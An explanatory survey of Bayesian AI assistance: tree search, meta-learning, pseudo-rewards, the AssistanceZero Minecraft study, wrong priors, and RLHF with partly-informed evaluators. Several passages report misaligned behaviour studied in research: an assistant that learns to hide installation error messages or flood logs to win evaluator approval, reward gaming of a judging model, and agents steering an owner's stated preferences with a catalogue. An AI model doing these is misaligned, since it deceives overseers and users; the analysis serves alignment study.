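1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief. If utility and feedback are uncertain, this state includes a hypothesis, such as an owner who wants a plain table and is inverted.
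2. Choose simulated actions one at a time, and let a simulator produce the observations that could follow if the drawn hypothesis were true.
3. Add up the utility that the drawn hypothesis assigns to the result.
4. For every history along the way, update the number of visits and the average utility from that point on.

The histories form a tree, which grows by one history per simulation. After a history $h$ in the tree, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

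$$V(ha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

Here $V(ha)$ is the average utility so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. With $c=10$ and 1,000 visits to $h$, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 8.3, and one tried 500 times gets 1.2. Once a simulation leaves the tree, a simple rule, such as choosing at random, picks the remaining actions.

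In the two-question example, suppose the owner is equally likely to be reliable or inverted. At first both questions have low estimated values, because each subtracts 1 from the reward and the random actions that follow make no use of the answers. The search still returns to them because of the bonus. Eventually it tries the test question, then the question about the table, then the order that fits both answers, which is worth 6.4 on average. Later simulations follow this path more often, and the estimated value of asking first rises towards the correct 4.4.

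Each simulated answer should change the belief, but POMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. It doesn't need to, because a simulation reaches a history only if its starting hypothesis happened to produce that history. The table shows what happens on average to 4,000 simulations in which the assistant asks the test question and then asks about the table.

| Drawn hypothesis | Simulations | Test answer correct | Then "plain" |
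|---|---|---|---|
| Wants plain, reliable | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Wants plain, inverted | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Wants ornate, reliable | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Wants ornate, inverted | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

Of the 1,000 simulations that reach the last column, 820 started with an owner who wants a plain table, which matches the probability of 0.82 given by Bayes' rule. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, prove that the simulations always follow the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, provided that simulated actions depend only on the history and not on the drawn hypothesis. If the simulated assistant asked about the table only when the drawn owner was reliable, 90% of the simulations that reached "plain" would have an owner who wants a plain table, and the search would value the order at 8 instead of 6.4.

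Drawing a hypothesis only at the start of each simulation greatly reduces the number of belief updates. With 10,000 simulations of 50 steps each, the agent updates its belief once per real action, whereas a search that updated it at every simulated step would need up to 500,000 updates. Thompson sampling also draws hypotheses from the belief, but *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that tree search can look further ahead because it combines many draws in a single tree.

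### Beliefs made of samples

An agent with too many hypotheses to list can represent its belief as a collection of samples, called *particles*. If 300 of 1,000 particles represent an inverted owner, the agent assigns probability 0.3 to the owner being inverted. After each real action and observation, POMCP picks a particle at random, simulates the same action from it, and keeps the result as a new particle if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough new particles.

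This method can lose hypotheses. If 1% of owners are inverted and the assistant starts with 100 particles, there is a 37% chance that no particle represents an inverted owner. An owner's type never changes, so later updates cannot add one, and the assistant will behave as though its prior had ruled out inverted owners. Using 1,000 particles reduces this risk to about 1 in 23,000, but a long interaction can still eliminate every particle that resembles the real owner.

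Silver and Veness faced the same problem in Battleship, where the hidden ships never move. After each shot they added new particles by altering existing ones, for example by swapping two ships of different sizes. A designer could similarly swap some owners' types, but would have to check that the altered particles still fitted the evidence, because otherwise the swaps would distort the belief.

### What the guarantees require

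Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's estimated values converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, provided that the belief is exact, the horizon is finite and $c$ is suitably chosen. A belief represented by particles is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. For discounted problems, Guez and colleagues prove that their algorithm, BAMCP, comes as close to optimal as the designer wishes if $c$ exceeds the largest possible total reward, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

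Neither theorem gives a sufficient number of simulations, and the hardness results suggest that no modest number could be enough for every problem. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search can go wrong for a long time when the best policy lies in a part of the tree that otherwise looks poor. This situation arises when questions are useful only in combination. If the assistant had ten questions to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of five was worth asking, random choices would find it once in 100,000 attempts on average.

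Guez and colleagues also checked BAMCP on bandit problems with known solutions. In one test, the agent chose between a machine that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 1 with unknown probability. The search was slowest to find the right answer when the two choices were almost equally good. In one such case, their values were 10.088 and 10.084, so the wrong choice would lose only 0.004.

In larger problems, researchers can usually only compare algorithms with each other. In one of Silver and Veness's tasks, a robot on a grid has to find out which rocks are valuable. With about 248,000 states and one second per move, POMCP scored 20.0, while an established planner that had computed for about 1,000 seconds beforehand scored 21.6. With four seconds per move, POMCP matched the planner. With 7.4 million states, the established planner could not run, POMCP scored 15.3, and simulation without a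 tree scored 7.6.

The tree helped less in Battleship, where POMCP was only slightly better than simulation without a tree, because many shots were almost equally good and the results varied widely by chance. In a version of the video game Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and about $10^{56}$ states, the tree raised the average score from 130 to 260.

Guez and colleagues tested agents that could see the state but did not know how their actions would change it. BAMCP scored highest on all four standard tasks. Its lead was tiny on the easiest (387.6 to 386.0) but substantial on a ten-by-ten grid (32.7 to 21.8). In a large maze, it ran 35 times faster when it sampled only the parts of a hypothesis that each simulation needed. An assistant choosing a table for an owner with forty tastes could likewise sample only his type and his taste in tables.

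*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that in work of this kind the belief usually covers how the environment behaves but not the reward function. The mathematics extends easily to unknown utility. A simulation can calculate utility from the drawn hypothesis and leave it out of the history, so the assistant need never observe its own score. But, as with QMDP, good results on tasks where the belief leaves out the reward function are only weak evidence about an assistant that has to learn its goal. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that BAMCP's successes have been in problems with discrete states and actions.

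### Training a network in advance

Tree search does its planning while the real owner waits. A designer can instead train a neural network on invented owners. Each training episode begins by drawing a hypothesis from the prior. The network chooses actions and sees the simulated owner's feedback, and at the end the training program scores the episode with the drawn utility function. It then adjusts the network so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. Over $N$ episodes, the average score is

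$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(\omega_i),\qquad (u_i,f_i)\sim P(u,f).$$

This is an estimate of the expected utility that defines a Bayes-optimal policy. A network that maximised it exactly would act as if it updated a belief, even if nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. The network needs a memory because the best action depends on the history. It also must not receive the score as an input, because no real owner will supply one.

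Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this idea on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks the network predicted the next observation, and in the other four it chose between two gambling machines with unknown odds. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task. By the end of training, the networks' predictions and earnings were almost identical to those of the optimal agents.

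Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' memories with the numbers an optimal agent has to store, which for a coin of unknown bias are just the counts of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate one kind of memory into the other. Translating a trained network's memory into the optimal agent's preserved its predictions and choices, but the reverse translation was not always accurate. They suspect that the networks store more than necessary, such as whether heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads occurred. The optimal agent's memory is the same after either sequence, so the order can't be recovered from it.

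Successful translation alone is weak evidence that a network performs Bayesian updating, because the memories of untrained networks often translated about as well. An untrained network can store nearly everything it sees without being able to use it. The match in behaviour is stronger evidence, but it comes from tiny problems in which the agent saw its rewards. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in harder problems the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may stop at a worse one. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 follow-up, changed the training to make agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral about both.

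In the two-question example, a network that has not yet learned to use the owner's answers loses 1 with every question. Training may therefore teach it to stop asking before it learns that two answers together are worth 6.4.

### Extra rewards for learning

Designers often address this problem with *pseudo-rewards*, which are extra rewards during training for behaviour that they expect to be useful, such as visiting new places. These can backfire. An agent rewarded whenever it fails to predict what comes next may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, because the changes always surprise it, even though it learns nothing useful from them.

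Lidayan and colleagues explain such successes and failures by splitting the value of an agent's position into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the expected return of the Bayes-optimal policy from the present situation, given only the initial beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's history adds to that return. A pseudo-reward helps if it corrects an agent's mistaken estimate of either part. Watching the random television adds nothing to either, so a bonus for watching it misleads the agent.

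They also prove which pseudo-rewards are safe. Let $\phi(h)$ be any number that the designer assigns to a history, called its *potential*. Suppose the agent receives the extra payment

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

at each step. In the discounted sum of these payments, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(h_t)=\gamma^{T}\phi(h_T)-\phi(h_0).$$

The last term is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks to zero over an endless interaction if $\phi$ is bounded. If the interaction has a fixed last step, the designer can set every final potential to zero. The pseudo-rewards then change every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Lidayan and colleagues prove that no other form of pseudo-reward guarantees this in every problem.

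Suppose each question in the two-question example lowers the score by 5, so the best policy is to ask nothing and order nothing. With a bonus of 3 for every question, the assistant would do better in training by asking one of each kind, for a score of $6.4-10+6=2.4$, but its actual score, without the bonuses, would be −3.6. If all the bonuses were instead subtracted when it finished, they would still encourage it to ask at the time, but its total in training would also be −3.6, so it would have no reason overall to ask.

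Lidayan and colleagues trained networks to choose between two gambling machines, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. Each network had ten plays and was given no information about which machine was which. Without pseudo-rewards, the networks learned only gradually to stop trying both machines too often. The researchers then added pseudo-rewards based on a potential, which was the number of plays on whichever machine had paid out first. The networks improved faster and still reached the best policy. When the researchers instead added that number directly to the reward as a bonus, the networks learned to stay with the first machine that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

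Their method also helped in a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When the researchers rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting rewards. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without pseudo-rewards. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so a designer still has to find a potential that leads training towards it.

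### An assistant that builds houses

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues combined tree search with a trained network and tested it on their Minecraft house-building game, in which only the person sees the blueprint. The person and the assistant build together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each empty or containing one of nine kinds of block. They can't talk, so the assistant must infer the design from what the person places and removes. The reward is 1 for each block that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and -1 for each wrong one.

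The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people designed in Minecraft. The researchers trained on some of the houses and tested on others. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment, and it can last 1,500 steps.

The assistant's network reads the history and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each of the assistant's possible next actions;
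- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- for every cell of the grid, a probability for each kind of block that the blueprint might contain there;
- a probability for each of the person's possible next actions.

The search uses all four. It selects the assistant's action by adding to each action's average value a bonus of

$$c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability from the first output. The factor $\pi$ keeps the search from spreading its effort evenly over thousands of useless actions. The search then draws the person's simultaneous action from the fourth output and calculates the new state of the grid. It finds the expected reward from the predicted blueprint. For example, if a cell should contain stone with probability 0.7, placing stone there is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$. When a simulation reaches a new history, the second output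 estimates the rest, so there is no need to play on at random.

POMCP would sample one complete blueprint and keep it for the whole simulation. This search averages over blueprints at each step and updates the network's prediction after each simulated action. If the network's predictions were exact, the two methods would produce simulated histories with the same probabilities. Because the predictions are not exact, errors can accumulate over a long simulation.

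The assistant practises with a simulated person. The training program then compares the assistant's predictions with the actual blueprint and the person's actual actions, and moves the first output towards the actions that the search preferred. Another training term keeps the predicted blueprint from drifting towards the houses seen most recently. In a smaller comparison, removing this term reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from about 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap. Without memory, the assistant built nothing useful.

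The main comparison used 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated person who imitated recorded human players. The rival method, PPO, is a standard way to train a policy from its rewards without search.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
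| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The assistant with PPO and memory had learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it got more reward by doing less. The two-question example has the same problem. The researchers got the PPO assistant to help a little by rewarding it only for its own actions and encouraging it to place correct blocks. They warn that an assistant trained this way might stop the person from acting so that it can earn the rewards itself.

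Removing the search after training did not worsen performance. The search was therefore useful mainly for training the network, which by the end could choose equally good actions without it. In this game, the computationally intensive planning happens during training, before the assistant interacts with people.

### Which simulated person to train with

The simulated person is the feedback process, so the assistant's interpretation of a placed block depends on how that person builds. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated person. Two learned to earn as much reward as possible. Three imitated recordings of five people playing alone, playing with a human assistant, or both. The last three used a method called piKL, in which one of the imitators suggests actions and tree search chooses among them.

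The table shows the two reward-maximising models, and the imitation and piKL models trained on all the recordings. A high prediction error means the model assigned low probability to what people did.

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
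| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. The piKL model came close to people in both building speed and individual actions. The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with piKL models were generally the most helpful, and those trained with reward-maximising models the least.

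These comparisons relied on only 18 recorded games. The imitation models have memory, so a single model could represent a mixture of skilled and unskilled players, and an assistant could learn during a game which kind it was working with. This is a narrow form of uncertainty about the feedback process, because all five people were trying to build the house they had been shown and none resembled an inverted owner.

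The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, using the piKL model as the simulated person. One predicted the person's next action and took that action when confident, as code-completion tools do. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. These two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively. AssistanceZero built 26.0% and also reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers did not test an assistant trained on people's ratings, the usual last stage of training for commercial chatbots, because single actions in the game are hard to rate.

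### The trial with people

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants: the expert-imitating assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of practice and did not tell participants which assistant was which.

Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale. The imitating assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0, with 90% margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5. Participants also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after a person removed one or two.

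The trial is good evidence that AssistanceZero is more useful in this game than the imitating assistant, since the gap in ratings is large compared with the margins of error. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because the sample was only sixteen people and the researchers tested the reduction in actions only against building alone, at the 5% significance level. Taking fewer actions also does not necessarily save time or effort, since a person may spend time watching the assistant and working out what it is doing.

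Nobody knows how far AssistanceZero falls short of the Bayes-optimal assistant, because no computer can find the optimum for a problem of this size. Participants found the human expert clearly more helpful than AssistanceZero, although the expert couldn't see the blueprint either and had to act on the same kind of evidence. This is a rough comparison, but even allowing for the difference between a helpfulness rating and the game's score, there is probably considerable room for improvement.

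The game is also easier than most real assistance. Participants had an exact blueprint in front of them, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The program could score every block. A wrong block lowers the score by 1, but removing it restores the point, so mistakes are easy to undo and often lead to an informative correction. Buying the wrong dining table is harder to undo if nobody will take it back. Finally, the researchers set the assistant's prior by choosing the training houses and the simulated person. The tests used new houses from the same collection, so the assistant's prior over designs was nearly right.

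### From blueprints to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would have to do well over a whole conversation without knowing the task at the start. They present this as future work and report no experiment.

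The proposal is harder to carry out than the Minecraft game because a judging model would replace the blueprint. A program can count wrong blocks exactly, but a language model can misjudge whether a task is complete, and training would reward an assistant for exploiting those mistakes. For coding tasks, the researchers suggest using a set of tests as the goal and hiding some of them from the simulated person. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the person had not noticed, but not bugs that none of the tests could detect.

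## What happens when the assumed priors are wrong

Every method so far starts from a chosen prior. That prior may give the true hypothesis too little probability or none at all. It may also include another hypothesis that no feedback can distinguish from the true one. More evidence helps in some of these cases and does harm in others.

### Too little weight, no weight, and ties

Suppose again that the owner is either reliable, and right nine times in ten, or inverted, and wrong nine times in ten. He is in fact inverted, but the designer gave this a probability of only 0.001. Each wrong answer to a test question multiplies the odds that he is inverted by nine, so the probability is 0.42 after three wrong answers and 0.87 after four. If the designer had started from one in a million, seven wrong answers would have raised it to 0.83. Evidence that can be gathered without losing utility therefore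 corrects a low prior quickly.

An assistant may never gather the evidence that would correct a wrong prior if gathering it reduces the payoff. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, an assistant that thinks the owner is 99.9% likely to be reliable won't test him. It asks about the table once and orders what he says. It expects a payoff of almost 7, but its average payoff with this owner is −9.

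If the designer gives inverted owners a prior probability of zero, no answer can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. An inverted owner who wants a plain table and is asked ten times will typically say "ornate" nine times and "plain" once. The assistant then puts the odds in favour of ornate at $9^{8}$, or about 43 million to one. If an owner instead answers by tossing a coin, one style will typically lead the other by about eight after 100 answers. The assistant becomes just as certain that the owner prefers a style picked by chance, and it can't detect either error from its belief alone.

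In the remaining case, the prior includes the truth, but another hypothesis predicts exactly the same feedback. For example, an owner who keeps saying "plain" may be reliable and want a plain table, or may say the opposite of what they want and prefer an ornate one. Suppose one designer builds an assistant that gives reliable owners a probability of 0.8, and another builds one that gives them 0.2. However many times the owner says "plain", the first assistant orders a plain table and the second an ornate one. Each expects to earn $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$, but one of them will earn −10.

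### Goals and errors from behaviour alone

This tie is an instance of a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer wants to recover $R$ from the resulting policy $p(R)$ alone. The paper assumes the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so that a lack of data can't explain a failure to recover $R$.

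Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given. For example, an owner who always buys plain furniture could prefer it, or could prefer ornate furniture but have a planner that leads to buying plain furniture regardless of preference.

| Planner | Reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what he values most | 1 for plain, 0 for ornate | Buys plain |
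| Picks what he values least | −1 for plain, 0 for ornate | Buys plain |
| Buys plain whatever he values | 0 for everything | Buys plain |

The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners, so it is undefined without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others, which states that if an observer knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

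Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any program that outputs a planner and a reward function also yields the behaviour, after the short extra step of applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
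2. Each explanation in the table can be built from a description of the behaviour with a few short instructions. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. From any explanation, a program can make its mirror image by flipping the sign of the reward function and having the planner flip it back. The mirror image has the opposite goals and nearly the same length.

Preferring simplicity therefore does not identify a person's true goals, and it may count against them. A sensible account of a person has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways him when he prices wine, and how much more it sways him when he prices chocolate. If such an account needs 100 bits more than the explanations in the table, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes it about $10^{30}$ times less probable than those explanations.

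The first two steps and the mirror-image result have proofs that assume a "reasonable" programming language, but the claim that sensible accounts are longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers, and with the long failure to find a simple recipe. The proofs also treat two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by at most a chosen constant, yet under a simplicity prior a difference of ten bits changes the probability by a factor of 1,024. Such a prior could therefore favour either the true goals or their mirror image, possibly depending on the choice of programming language.

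### What substantive assumptions buy and what they cost

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small set of them into the agent.

The two-question example already assumes that the owner is as reliable about tables as he is about paintings. The test question distinguishes between the two owners only if this is true, and no observation of the kind the assistant receives could confirm it.

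A richer assumption might let an agent predict a person's attitude to things he has never encountered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the problem of making such predictions the *value generalization problem*. The person would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show it. Statistics about other people help a music service recommend songs, but there are no earlier cases for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe. An agent that can change more of the world has to judge more of these outcomes correctly.

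De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem can be solved, because people value most things for the sake of other things. In his scheme the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference $o$ makes to the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, even if she has never thought about it. By the same reasoning an agent could infer that she would dislike a catastrophe that nobody has lived through.

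De Font-Reaulx's argument is philosophical, and he reports no test of it. It also requires knowing what the person believes about causes. Someone who refuses the flu vaccine may not mind the flu, or may think the vaccine is useless, so the agent must still decide whether the refusal reflects a goal or an error. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an agent should do for people who value smoking only because they believe it is harmless.

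More realistic assumptions about people also require more effort and computation. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that most systems treat people as noisy but unbiased. They want models that differ between people and situations and change over time, but they acknowledge that such models will probably make learning harder, since researchers chose the simple ones to keep it tractable. If a person may have any combination of ten biases, there are 1,024 possible human models to consider for each utility function.

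### The dispute over steering the learning process

In 2020, Armstrong and Rohin Shah, who was then preparing a paper on assistance games, argued about how much of this difficulty a Bayesian design removes. In the forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong claimed that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because what an agent learns depends almost entirely on the assumption that links what people do to what they want. An agent might assume that people know their own reward function and pursue it with only random mistakes. People who have been given heroin ask for more, so this agent would conclude that giving someone heroin is an efficient way to satisfy them.

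Shah replied that this depends on the design. If one program estimates the reward from behaviour and a separate program acts to get a high estimate, the second will steer the first towards rewards that are easy to satisfy. An agent that is optimal in an assistance game has no such separate target, because the reward function is fixed from the start and the agent maximises expected reward under its prior. As the existence proof showed, it also cannot expect to shift its own belief in a chosen direction. It may still form wrong beliefs about the reward, but it won't deliberately cause them.

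Armstrong answered in a second post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He argued that an agent can be perfectly Bayesian about a fixed reward function and still behave as if it were steering, if that function depends on what the person says. For example, a doctor who may operate only with consent has a reason to obtain it. The difficulty therefore shifts to the assumptions about which reward functions are possible and what counts as evidence for them.

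A small example can test both claims. An owner is equally likely to want a plain or an ornate table. The table he wants is worth 10 if it is ornate but only 4 if it is plain, because plain tables are expensive where he lives. The wrong table is worth 0. The assistant can ask him a neutral question, which he answers truthfully, or it can first show him a glossy catalogue, after which he says "ornate" whatever his taste. The catalogue does not change his taste.

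| Assistant | Expects from neutral question | Expects from catalogue | Actually earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimator that takes every answer at face value | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| One Bayesian agent that knows the catalogue sways everyone | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| One Bayesian agent that thinks all answers are truthful and does not know about the catalogue's effect | 7 | 7 | 7 or 5 |
| One Bayesian agent that knows the catalogue's effect and assumes people always say what they want | 7 | 10 | 5 |

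The first assistant shows the catalogue because it can predict that its estimator will report 10. Its belief that the owner wants an ornate table is certain to rise from one half to one, which no correct use of Bayes' rule allows. The second assistant assumes the right feedback process and asks neutrally. The third is indifferent between the two questions, so if it shows the catalogue, it does so by accident. These results support Shah.

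The last assistant supports Armstrong. It assumes that the catalogue cannot sway the man, so it needs another explanation for why he says "ornate" after seeing it when he would otherwise have said "plain". The remaining explanation is a utility function under which he wants an ornate table if he has seen the catalogue and a plain one if he has not. That function is fixed, and showing him the catalogue leaves the assistant's belief about it at one half, so the assistant shows it to him without breaking any rule of probability.

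The last assistant could not learn from any of the owner's answers that the second one is right, because a swayed owner and an owner with a conditional taste say the same things in every situation. This is another tie between goals and errors. Armstrong's post adds that a rule against changing people's preferences would be too crude a way to break the tie. Someone who expects to hate strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people would accept an assistant that persuaded him to try them, but not one that forced heroin on him.

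Armstrong and Shah disagreed less than it seemed. Armstrong noted that he had misread Shah, and Shah granted that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". Shah had claimed only that an optimal agent does not rig its learning relative to its own prior. That claim holds, but it does not protect against a bad prior. Armstrong also warned that a rule such as "start at even odds and believe what the programmer says" looks like a prior with an update but can still be rigged.

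### People who are still learning what they want

In simulation, researchers can choose the person's true behaviour and then give the robot a wrong model of it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* did this in 2019 with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person proposed an option, the robot chose which one to take, and only the person saw the reward. The person initially knew nothing about the options. The researchers trained a neural network to help each kind of learner, and another to help a person who already knew the best option and chose it except for occasional random mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

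| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a payment, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still prove good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored that the person was still learning, its help was worse than no help in four cases out of five. (The correct model shows a loss in the last row because the training was only approximate and the person already played almost optimally.) A proof in the same paper suggests how this harm happens. If an option happens to give a good reward early, the person proposes it again. The robot mistakes the repetition for knowledge and sticks to that option, so the person never sees enough of the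 others to change his mind.

The robot's inferences were also poor. For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that assumed the person already knew the payment probabilities had, after observing five choices, given the true values less weight than its prior did.

A wrong model of learning was not always harmful. The robot trained on the person in the first row helped all four of the less skilled learners. The robot trained on the Gittins index player lowered the earnings of every kind of person except the one in the fourth row. Simple rules stood in for people in these tests, and the task has no lasting consequences. But *AssistanceZero* compared simulated builders and also found that assistants trained with unrealistically efficient ones were generally the least helpful.

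*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about how much an observer can learn from a person who is still learning, and reports no experiments. It first assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own regret.

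Nothing beyond low regret can be guaranteed. A learner who always picks the oak chair may think oak is the only good chair or may like all chairs equally, and has no regret in either case. This record of choices doesn't help an assistant pick a second choice when oak has sold out.

An observer can infer the rewards more reliably if the learner makes mistakes of a known form. Suppose the learner picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is his current estimate of its reward, and his estimates approach the truth. If he ends up picking oak 60% of the time, steel 30% and wicker 10%, and $\beta$ is 1, then oak is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than steel and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ more than wicker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's errors add up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, the observer's do too, up to a logarithmic factor. The observer's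 average error per round therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows.

Here the information comes from the mistakes, but an observer can use it only if they know $\beta$. If $\beta$ were actually 2, both differences would be half as large.

### Evaluators who lack information

Even a person with settled, consistent goals can mislead an agent if he does not see everything that happened. Many companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of results, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to score well on it. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns from an evaluator who sees only part of the situation. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares results by their average value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores the belief and credits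 each result with the value the evaluator thought it had.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, since the fault will take longer to find. When the evaluator sees an empty log, he thinks it 80% likely that the assistant did nothing and 20% likely that it hid an error. He therefore values the empty log at $0.8\times0+0.2\times(-6)=-1.2$. The assistant learns to hide errors, because −1.2 is better than the −5 it would get for a visible error.

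Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training can go wrong, both judged against a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator, on average, overestimates its results by more than the reference policy's and thinks it is at least as good. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates its results by less than the reference policy's but its true value is lower, as when an assistant fills the screen with reassuring logs that waste the evaluator's time. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a suboptimal policy learned in this way shows at least one of these faults.

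A designer who knows how the evaluator forms beliefs can sometimes undo the damage. If the designer learns from other comparisons that an untouched computer is worth 0, they can solve $0.2v=-1.2$ and recover the true value of −6 for a hidden error. If the evaluator never learns for certain that the computer is untouched, his choices fit many pairs of values, including −1.5 for an untouched computer and 0 for a hidden error. Lang and colleagues give examples of both kinds, and in those where the true values can be recovered, the method tolerates small errors in the assumed belief, though how small depends on the case. Here, a designer who put the evaluator's suspicion at 25% instead of 20% would infer −4.8, and the assistant would go back to hiding errors.

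Evaluators also have beliefs about the agent's skill. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether these beliefs affect the preferences people give. They recruited 259 people online to help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

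Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The researchers also counted only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a designer who interprets a choice of the slower clip as a preference for slow driving may be measuring distrust of the car.

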